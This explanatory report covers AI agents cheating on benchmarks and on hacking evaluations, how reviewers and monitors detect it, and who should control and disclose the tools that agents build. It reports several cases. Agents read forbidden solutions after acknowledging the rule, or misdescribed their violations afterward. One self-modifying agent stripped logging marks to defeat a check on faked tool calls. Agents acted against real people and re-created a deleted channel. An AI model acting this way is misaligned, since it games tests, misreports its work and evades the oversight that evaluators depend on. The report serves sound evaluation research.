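The middle column covers 21 models, because Grok 4.20 ended most of its exercises almost at once in that condition.

In the first condition, nobody had forbidden searching, so calling it "cheating" depends on what the evaluator intended. Kouremetis and colleagues also count a search as cheating even if it finds nothing. The 33.0% therefore measures how often agents search when nobody has told them not to. The other two figures measure how often agents break a stated rule.

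The severe rule cut attempts by about three-quarters. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a larger effect from an earlier study of coding tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, in which stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

Eight of the 22 models still passed at least one exercise by cheating under the severe rule. In seven cases, the agent mentioned this rule and then broke it. For example, after about 145 messages on one exercise, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and wrote that it should not read the solution. About 80 messages later, after more failed attempts, it opened the solution and used it.

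The rules also worked better against some kinds of cheating than others. Agents searched the web for answers on 161 tasks with no rule and on 25 with the severe rule. They looked for answers inside their own sandbox on 15 tasks with no rule, 29 with the standard rule and 20 with the severe rule, although both rules forbade it. Seven models did this under the severe rule but not when there was no rule. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have redirected some of the cheating. The counts are small, so the increase could be chance, but there is no sign that the rules reduced this behaviour. Perhaps agents find this boundary harder to recognise, since searching through files is ordinary work for a hacking agent.

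### What the solve rate shows about ability

The *pass rate* is the share of tasks that an agent passes by any route, and the *solve rate* is the share it passes with no sign of cheating. With no rule, the pass rate was 15 points higher on average. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to cheating and say it inflated some scores as much as fivefold. Their most extreme case is GPT-5.4, which passed 10 exercises but showed no sign of cheating on only 2 of them.

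That probably exaggerates how much the model depended on cheating, since GPT-5.4 passed 9 exercises cleanly under the standard rule. Claude Opus 4.8 is an even clearer example. It passed 19 exercises with no rule, 8 of them cleanly, and 20 with the standard rule, all of them cleanly. Evidently it could already do most of these exercises, and searching only saved it some work. A low solve rate from a run without a rule shows how rarely the agent worked unaided, which may be quite different from how often it could have.

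On some other exercises, though, models rarely passed without the published solution. The 22 models passed three of the cryptography exercises a total of 37 times across the three conditions, and only one of those passes was clean. The pass rate on these exercises measured little except the ability to find that solution.

Each model attempted each exercise only once per condition. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four exercises by chance, so the averages are much more reliable than single-model results. This variation also makes it hard to tell whether the severe rule was too strict. Opus 4.8 solved six fewer exercises under the severe rule than under the standard one, but one drop of that size among so many models isn't surprising, and the average solve rate hardly changed.

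### Attempts in AISI's tests

Every task in AISI's hacking tests has a defined scope and a set of rules. In results from July 2026, AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each rate comes from 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. At that sample size, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of neighbouring models could easily be due to chance.

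Kouremetis and colleagues also tested three of these models. AISI's rates for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 fall between that study's rates under the standard and severe rules, while its rate for GPT-5.5 is higher than both. The exercises were different, so this is about as much agreement as one could expect.

AISI's rates are lower bounds because its automatic monitor misses some cases. AISI also reviews traces by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. Neither study found a link between a model's capability and how often it cheats. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal, so an evaluator can't assume that a rule that worked on one model will work on its successor.

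An evaluator who relied on asking models afterwards whether they had broken the rules would miss many violations. When AISI asked, the models didn't consistently admit to what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often said that it was allowed, though AISI points out that this may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

Reading the model's written reasoning also misses some cheating. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it writes out its reasoning only for some actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

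Access to an agent's reasoning still helps detect cheating. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich (2026) had a language model judge traces of agents exploiting faulty tasks, with and without the agents' reasoning. The judge's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.92 without the reasoning. AUC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen cheating run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so the judge put about 8% of such pairs in the wrong order instead of 3%. The loss is noticeable, but most of the evidence was evidently in the agents' actions.

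### Technical limits and the work they block

A technical limit applies whether or not the agent follows its prompt. For example, a search fails if the sandbox has no network connection. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore recommend prompts as a first layer of protection, backed by technical controls.

Each kind of limit still leaves some ways to use forbidden tools, and each can interfere with legitimate work. In the table, a task image is the prepared copy of the sandbox that every run starts from.

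| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Legitimate work it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Looking up published answers | Answers in the sandbox or the model's memory | Installing software, reading manuals |
| Allowlist of sites | Looking up answers anywhere else | Answers on a permitted site | Using a helpful site that nobody listed |
| Cleaned task images | Finding leaked solutions in the files | Answers online | Learning from a project's history, if the evaluator deletes all of it |
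| Hidden tests | Programs that only fit the visible tests | A correct solution copied from elsewhere | Valid solutions that the tests didn't anticipate |

CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. In its cyber evaluations, agents may install software packages and visit certain listed sites, because CAISI had seen them use the internet legitimately there. For example, they read software documentation, and in cryptography exercises they consulted a public database of factorised numbers. Using the database comes close to looking up part of the answer, but CAISI counts it as legitimate.

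Even coding tests are harder to run offline, because someone has to predict which packages each task needs and install them in advance. An agent that would have chosen an unusual library has to work without it. CAISI warns that an evaluation that prevents legitimate strategies may fail to show what a model could do in a realistic setting.

Cleaning the task images has fewer drawbacks, provided the evaluator removes only what leaks the answer. The AI developer Poolside did this when testing its own models. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to cheating through leaked version histories or web searches for solutions. Poolside removed the leaked histories, offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and checked its runs afterwards with a language model and by hand. It reports no significant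 cheating, although it was judging its own models and gives no counts. It also compared its scores with figures other developers had published. If some of those figures came from the leaky versions, the comparison was slightly unfair to Poolside.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public and cleaning could not make them private again.

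The grader can also have flaws, which isolating the sandbox doesn't fix. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five terminal-agent benchmarks and found that frontier models could exploit 323 of them (16%) given only the task description. The audit measured how many tasks models could exploit, not how often agents do so in ordinary evaluations.

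### Guards on a test of faster code

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 722 numerical programs to speed up and combines several technical limits. The agent submits its own code, so a list of supplied tools covers little of what it may do. Most of the limits therefore concern what the submitted program does when the grader runs it.

The grader generates its test inputs in secret and uses different sets for practice scores and the final grade. The practice tool shows the agent only its program's speedup, not the program's output. The sandbox exposes only the type of processor that the task is about. Automatic checks flag submissions with suspicious operations in the source code or speedups the hardware couldn't deliver, and a person then inspects them. The checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, or about 0.5%. That count may include programs that broke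 no rules, and it leaves out any that used tricks the checks don't look for.

Budanaz and colleagues also relaxed some of the guards to see whether they were necessary. When the inputs were the same on every run, one program appeared to be 5,309 times as fast as the original because it saved an earlier result and returned it. On new inputs it was 20 times as fast, a substantial improvement by the agent that the false speedup had hidden.

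Another agent tried to use the practice tool to learn about the secret inputs, but it gained nothing because the final grade used a different set. The designers could have prevented such attempts by removing the practice tool, but that would also have hurt honest agents' results. On some of the tasks, agents with no practice scores and only one submission wrote programs that ran at 0.88 times the speed of those from agents with unlimited practice scores and submissions. Grading on a second set of secret inputs gave the same protection and let agents keep the feedback.

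Twelve other submissions relied on a pattern in the sample inputs that wasn't part of the task. They failed on the hidden inputs, which didn't follow the pattern. Nothing prevented the agents from reading the program that generated the samples, so it is hard to say whether they had cheated or just made a bad assumption. The distinction didn't matter for scoring, because the programs were wrong either way.

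These guards suit tasks where a grader can keep producing new inputs. They wouldn't help much on Cybench, where each exercise has one flag and a copied flag is as correct as one the agent found by solving the exercise.

### What reviewers of traces miss

Technical limits don't block all forbidden tool use, so evaluators also have to read the traces. They usually have a language model read them first, because long runs can contain hundreds of messages.

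CAISI started its review system with reviewer models that flagged too much. An early version might flag every internet search, for example, and people would then check the results and refine the instructions. CAISI found that the reviewers became more reliable when they were given the intended solution, whether the agent had passed, and examples of both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It also combines the verdicts of several reviewer models, because a single one occasionally flags acceptable behaviour or misses unacceptable behaviour.

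The study of Cybench prompts checked for violations with a language model and a program that searched for suspicious patterns. The language model looked again where the two disagreed, and a person made the final check. Kouremetis and colleagues added the later steps because the model did well on short traces but overlooked violations in traces of more than 100 messages. The pattern search also flagged legitimate commands, because an agent may attack a target server with the same command that would count as cheating in its own sandbox. A further check was needed to determine where the command ran.

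The researchers did not test the first reviewer's accuracy independently before the study. They relied on results from related work and on their own inspection of several hundred traces, so the error rate of the whole procedure is unknown. Any violations the reviewers missed would make the solve rate too high, and any runs they flagged wrongly would make it too low.

The definition of cheating can affect a reported rate more than errors in detecting it. The Meerkat study, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, audited traces from several benchmarks and, according to Kouremetis and colleagues, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench traces (3.4%). Kouremetis and colleagues deliberately gave their own agents no instruction against cheating and found it in 78 of 210 passes (37.1%). But they used different models, and they counted searching for a solution as cheating even if the agent never obtained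 one, as well as looking for answers in the sandbox. The tenfold difference therefore doesn't mean that Meerkat missed nine out of ten cases. A cheating rate should be reported with the definition used and the instructions the agents received.

Publishing traces lets other people check the reviewers' work. SWE-bench hosts the logs of its leaderboard entries, so after the leak through version histories became known, outsiders could see which results it had affected.

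### When the entrant breaks the rules

Rules in a prompt apply to the model, but on an open leaderboard a separate person or company supplies the harness and can break the rules before the model does anything.

Terminal-Bench has dealt with several such cases. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs' agent OB-1 seemed to have taken first place. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a five-minute limit. This raised the limit on 75 tasks and lowered it on 3. The organisers believed it was an honest mistake, replaced the score with a footnote and asked for a new run. OB-1 still came first with the correct limits.

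Later cases were more serious. Terminal-Bench reports that OB-1 had carried encrypted solutions inside the agent program. The organisers removed it from the leaderboard, and the company apologised publicly. The organisers also removed QuantFlow's Pilot, which had uploaded each task's tests along with the agent. QuantFlow said this was an accident, and the organisers invited it to resubmit.

Terminal-Bench now penalizes entrants and models differently. It removes the whole submission if an entrant alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives its agent information about particular tasks. If the model finds a loophole by itself, such as a solution on the internet, only that attempt scores zero.

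The ForgeCode agent begins each task by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The organisers listed this as cheating by an entrant, but applied the milder penalty of scoring those attempts as zero. When an agent writes its own instructions, it can be hard to say whether the harness or the model broke the rule.

Entrants must now submit a trace for every passing attempt, and a language model reviews each one. Entrants can dispute its findings. The organisers also plan to publish the reviewer so that entrants can check their runs before submitting. This should prevent some accidental violations, although a dishonest entrant could use the reviewer to learn what it misses. The entrant's own software produces the trace, so the trace may leave out what the entrant wants to hide. The safest arrangement is for the organisers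 to run the agents themselves, but this is more work and requires entrants to hand over their software.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Once a reviewer finds a violation, the evaluator has to decide how it affects the score. In an example from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, this decision mattered more than anything else. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. Its violations included extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

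METR calculated the time horizon using three methods. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the same methods to Claude Opus 4.8's Cybench runs with no rule in the prompt.

| Runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | 95% interval | Claude Opus 4.8, exercises passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 8 of 8 (100%) |
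| Count normally | Over 270 hours | Not given | 19 of 23 (83%) |

METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust, partly because its suite has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours long or more, so a few changed results on long tasks can move the estimate a lot. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

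Leaving out the runs with cheating biases the score. Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 15 exercises and passed 11 of them. Without those 15, only the 8 exercises it solved unaided remain, and its score becomes perfect. Agents are likely to look for shortcuts when a task is difficult, so this method tends to remove the hard tasks. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

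METR usually counts violations as failures, which makes sense because a run with cheating doesn't show that the model could have done the task properly. But the model might have been able to, so this method can underestimate its ability. Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 23 exercises when the prompt forbade searching, so the 35% was far too low an estimate. Underestimating is the more harmful error when an evaluator is looking for dangerous abilities. Where possible, it is better to close the loophole and run the task again, as Anthropic did with its flagged BrowseComp questions.

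Counting violations as ordinary successes is the hardest choice to defend, at least when the rule was explicit, because it puts models that obey at a disadvantage. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each passed 17 of the 23 exercises, so a leaderboard based on the pass rate would show a tie. But Opus 4.6 cheated on 5 of its 17 passes, and GPT-5.5 cheated on none. That difference is only just larger than the variation expected from chance, but a ranking that ignored it would give GPT-5.5 no credit for following the instruction. Developers would also have less reason to train models to follow such rules, because doing so could only lower their scores.

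CAISI advises that people can find and discard the affected runs after the test if violations are rare, but that the grader should automatically fail any run that breaks a rule if they are common. An automatic check can wrongly fail an honest entrant, so a right of appeal like Terminal-Bench's is worth having. Failing an agent for a search that the prompt didn't prohibit is harder to justify, and the evaluator would do better to add the rule and repeat the run.

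## Who should control the tools that agents make

When an evaluator adds a rule and repeats a test, programs the agent wrote the first time may still be in the sandbox. If nobody inspects or deletes them, the next agent can use them as though they were part of the test. Someone therefore has to decide what agents may build, what they may keep, and who is responsible if a saved tool later does harm. Companies using agents for ordinary work face the same decisions.

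### What an approved list doesn't cover

Approving a code interpreter means accepting programs that nobody has written yet, rather than judging one that already exists, as with a calculator or a search tool.

This makes it hard to describe an agent's tools in advance. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out of a 2025 workshop with about 140 experts, offers two ways to classify them. The first is by purpose, according to whether a tool helps a model perceive its environment, reason about it or act on it. Running code counts as acting. But an agent with an interpreter can write a program that reads web pages, which belongs under perception, or a game simulator, which belongs under reasoning. If a developer lists only a single action tool at the start of a run, the list may be wrong an hour later.

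The second classification sorts tools by what they may change and whether they work in a trusted environment. It suits self-written tools better, because a program normally can't do more than its environment allows. NIST notes that many developers constrain "otherwise plausibly unlimited tools like code execution" in this way. Neither classification has a category for tools that an agent writes.

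A tool written by one model can also be used by another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own software, including its tools. Its first version could only view or replace whole files, while later versions could view selected lines and replace particular pieces of text. The agent made these changes while running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final version solved 59.5% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 19.0% for the original version. Some of that gain came from other changes, such as making several attempts at each task. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet benefited from software written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and any faults in that software would have carried over too.

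Agents can also inherit things that nobody meant to pass on. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. One agent left accounts and other materials on a public website, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents reused them. Deleting the agents' sandboxes would not have removed this material.

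The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters, and some prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, so the figures don't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

Deleting what agents have made may not be enough either. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI's agents used an internal software store as a message board. After the company deleted the board, the agents re-created it another way.

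### Faulty tools and unsafe uses

The most direct evidence on the safety of stored tools comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by a different team from the one behind HackDetect. Shao, Ren and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks. The first was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second called for the same kind of tool in a situation where security mattered. For example, an agent might write a program that unpacks an archive, then use it on a malicious archive.

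The team ran 25 such pairs with each of eight models, and a language model judged whether the agent handled the second task safely. It attributed each unsafe run either to a flaw in the tool or to the agent's unsafe use of a sound tool, usually by leaving out a check. The table shows four of the models and the average for all eight.

| Model | Unsafe runs | Flawed tool | Sound tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
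| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average of all eight | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

These rates are high partly because each pair targeted a known type of vulnerability, so they don't show how often a stored tool causes trouble in ordinary work. With only 25 pairs, the 20-point gap between the best and worst models could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and also had the lowest unsafe rate as an agent, so a second judge would have been useful. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

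The split between causes matters more for deciding how to control tools. If a reviewer caught every flawed tool and the agent replaced it with a sound one, that would remove the flaws behind 34.5% of runs, but not the misuse of sound tools in another 31.0%. The agent would presumably misuse some of the replacements too. About 47% of the runs without a flawed tool were unsafe, so if the same rate applied to runs with replacements, perfect review would reduce the unsafe share only from 65.5% to about 47%. Review would also help some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 had the same total, but flawed tools caused far more of Qwen3's unsafe runs.

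A tool that passes review may need another review later. In another example, an agent wrote a program to find personal details in customer records, such as names and phone numbers. It later used the program on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. A reviewer might have been right to approve the program for the customer records.

Shao and colleagues therefore propose two checks. Software would scan a new tool for known weaknesses before the agent stores it, and a language model would judge the tool again before each use in a new context. They haven't tested this proposal.

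### An agent that disabled a check

Keeping a record of what agents build is an alternative to reviewing every tool beforehand. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, kept an archive of its versions so people could see which change led to which result. In its main experiments, it raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0% without anyone approving the individual changes.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling the tool. For instance, it might report that all the tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers had the agent's software put special marks around real tool calls in the log. If those marks appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a call, and the agent lost points.

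One version of the agent got a perfect score after only two rounds of changes. It had removed the marks from the logging, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the check's code from the agent, and they report that this kind of thing happened more often when the agent could see the code. But the check still relied on a log that the agent's own software produced. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent has built should therefore record it with software that the agent can't change. The researchers raise the related idea of making part of the system unmodifiable and letting that part evaluate and halt the rest.

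This single case comes from a 150-round run that scored each version on only three tasks. It shows that a self-modifying agent can undermine a check on its own behaviour, but not how often current agents would do so. The researchers could identify the change responsible because they had kept the earlier versions.

### Approval, records or limits

People who want control over self-written tools can require approval before an agent uses a new one. They can let agents build tools freely but keep records and name someone responsible. Or they can make no special rule for these tools and instead limit what any code can access, whoever wrote it.

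**Approval.** The two checks that Shao and colleagues propose are forms of approval. Some people also want humans to approve riskier actions. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed submissions to NIST on agent security and found that human oversight scaled to the risk was among the most frequent requests.

Approving every tool would take a lot of time. Live-SWE-agent wrote an average of 3.28 tools per task in a sample of SWE-bench tasks. At that rate, it would write about 1,640 tools for the full set of 500 tasks. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 137 hours, and the agents would have to wait. Review can also distort a test. A reviewer who rejects a program because it fails on negative numbers has helped debug it, so the agent's score partly reflects the reviewer's skill.

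Automatic reviewers are faster, but they can miss a lot. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. When explicitly told to assess safety first, two models refused about 69% of the time, but still let nearly a third through. The inserted code came from somebody else and was hard to spot, so a model might do better or worse at finding honest mistakes in its own programs.

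**Records and a responsible person.** The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to letting agents create tools freely while keeping records. Prime Agent's stored versions serve a similar purpose. The submissions to NIST also frequently asked for agents to be monitored as they run, for a way to undo their actions, and for each agent to have an identity with limited credentials. Such an identity would make it easier to trace a tool to the agent that wrote it. NIST (2026) lists a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents among its current work.

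Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people create agents and give them their tasks, "and so people have to take responsibility for that." For a tool used in one run, the natural person to hold responsible is whoever ran the agent. Responsibility is less clear when another team's agent picks up the tool six months later, but the later team seems the better choice because it decided to load the tool and knows the new use. The original team would still owe the later team an accurate description of the tool and a warning about any flaws it knew of.

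Records are easy to make but useful only if somebody reads them in time. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity in its hacking exercise after the fact, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. Martin considers the lack of monitoring the common failure in several recent incidents. Restoring an earlier version of a program is easy, but it doesn't undo messages the program has already sent to strangers.

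**Limits on all code.** In the simplest approach, the evaluator controls the network, files, credentials and running time, and doesn't ask which programs the agent wrote. Many benchmarks already do roughly this. Requests to NIST for "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs, also support this approach when they cover code execution. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that basic security principles still apply to agents but need some adaptation, which only partly supports having no special rule for tools that agents make.

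Limits work even on tools that nobody anticipated. In a separate case, during a test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI reports that the attempt failed because it had built those systems securely. A review of the programs in the sandbox might have missed this code, since it ran elsewhere.

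But limits can't prevent harm that an agent does with access it legitimately has. The program that left ages and postal codes in medical records didn't need any forbidden file or connection. Limits also do little to keep benchmark scores valid, since a solver runs just as well offline.

These approaches work better together. Limits on what code can reach should probably come first, because without them the agent might be able to alter the record or bypass approval. For a throwaway script in an offline sandbox, limits and an ordinary trace are likely to be enough.

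Approval is worth the effort mainly when a tool will outlast the run, pass to another agent or gain access to something new. This happens far less often than agents write scripts. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, produced 80 new versions in a run of about two weeks, fewer than six a day, so a person could have looked at all of them. A tool needs a second review when its use changes, because it can be safe for one purpose and harmful for another.

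### What official guidance covers

NIST and CAISI offer the most detailed official guidance on tool conditions, and it is voluntary. CAISI's proposal for benchmark specifications doesn't cover self-written tools. NIST AI 800-2, a broader draft document, sets out practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks of language models and agents, and for reporting the results. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to encourage industry-led standards, which might eventually include specific rules for self-written tools.

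The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance explicitly excludes tests of agents, although it says many of the same practices apply to them. It, too, says nothing about tools that an agent writes.

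Even so, several of its recommendations would be useful for such tools. It says that grading should always be comparable between models, but the settings used to produce the answers may differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do. It asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why. It also recommends keeping full logs, including the model's interactions with its environment.

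When an agent has stored tools, even a full log of its run may leave out information that other evaluators need. Suppose an agent starts a test with a saved program called *check_logs*. The log may include the agent's call to the program and the result, but not the program itself. Another evaluator then couldn't repeat the run or find out whether the program contained answers. Recording the model's name and version wouldn't solve this, because the program isn't part of the model. The original evaluator would need to save a copy of the whole tool library at the start of the test and another at the end.

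The network also warns evaluators not to adjust prompts and settings on the tasks that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The warning is about adjustments by evaluators, but an agent that builds its library on the final tasks creates much the same problem. Building the library on practice tasks and freezing it before the test would avoid this.

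The network also points to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter says that evaluations of models must be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. All three requirements affect how an evaluator should treat self-written tools, though none is specifically about tools.

Internal validity is roughly whether a result reflects what the test was meant to measure rather than a flaw in it. A stored program that contains answers would undermine it. External validity is whether the result carries over to real conditions, so an evaluator would need a reason to forbid self-written tools if users' agents will have them. Reproducibility is harder to achieve, because an agent that starts from scratch may write different tools every time. An evaluator could freeze the tools and repeat the run to check whether the result holds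 for that set, or have the agent write new tools in each run to see how much the score varies when tool-making is part of the test. The second option seems more informative for a decision about a model's abilities.

### Who should disclose tool conditions

Tool conditions matter most when a score determines whether a developer has to add safeguards. AI developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to particular safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

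Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half the tasks in a hacking test. Its new model solves 38% without code execution, 47% when it writes new tools for each task, and 56% when it keeps its tools from one task to the next. All three scores are accurate, but only the last is high enough to require the safeguards. If the developer reports 47% and doesn't mention that the agent had to delete its tools after each task, readers will reasonably conclude that the model is below the threshold.

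For this purpose the 56% should normally count, because the test is meant to measure what a determined user could do with the model. It should not count if the stored tools contain answers to the test, since those would not help a user on a new target. The evaluator therefore has to know where the library came from.

No single party always has all of this information. The table shows who is best placed to report each condition.

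| Condition | Who can report it | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that run behind the model's interface | Developer | How much of the score comes from software other than the model |
| Safety filters on or off | Developer and evaluator | Whether a low score reflects refusals or a lack of ability |
| Network access, time and spending limits | Evaluator | Whether a real user would have had more |
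| Whether the agent could write, run and keep tools | Evaluator | Which of the three scores in the example they are looking at |
| Tools in the library at the start | Whoever supplied the library | Whether it held general methods or stored answers |
| Settings tried and discarded | Whoever did the elicitation | How hard anyone tried to find the model's best performance |

The developer should be responsible for ensuring that the complete account exists, because it made the promise and decides whether to release the model. But it may also want a high score in its launch announcement and a low one in its safety report, and it could get both honestly by giving the model different tools. A simple remedy would be to require an explanation whenever a model has fewer tools in a safety test than in the tests used to advertise it.

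An outside evaluator also shouldn't need the developer's permission to publish the conditions it controlled. METR says that OpenAI's review of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol changed none of the conclusions, but readers have to take its word for that. They wouldn't have to if the evaluator had a clear right to publish.

Full disclosure can be risky for hacking tests, since a library of working attack tools could help attackers. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their traces private. When an evaluator can't share traces, NIST suggests sharing the test configuration and the method used to review the traces. Similarly, a public report could state whether the agent wrote and kept tools, how many it started with and where those came from. An independent evaluator, or a regulator with the power to request access, could inspect the tools' code in confidence.

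It is less clear whether such disclosure should be a legal duty. Martin is wary of legislating after every incident, and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may be enough for failures in testing. Anthropic has called for stronger shared standards on how evaluators build and secure test environments. Those standards could sensibly include rules on stored tools, but a voluntary standard does little when a company can avoid a costly safeguard by reporting less. At the least, a developer that makes a safety promise conditional on a test score should include the tool conditions in the promise.

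The conditions can also change after release. Users' agents may build up libraries of tools that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests, so people may be able to do more with the same model. A developer can't retest every time a customer saves a script. But if it tested an agent that deleted its tools after each task, and later sells a service that keeps them, it should repeat the test with the tools kept.
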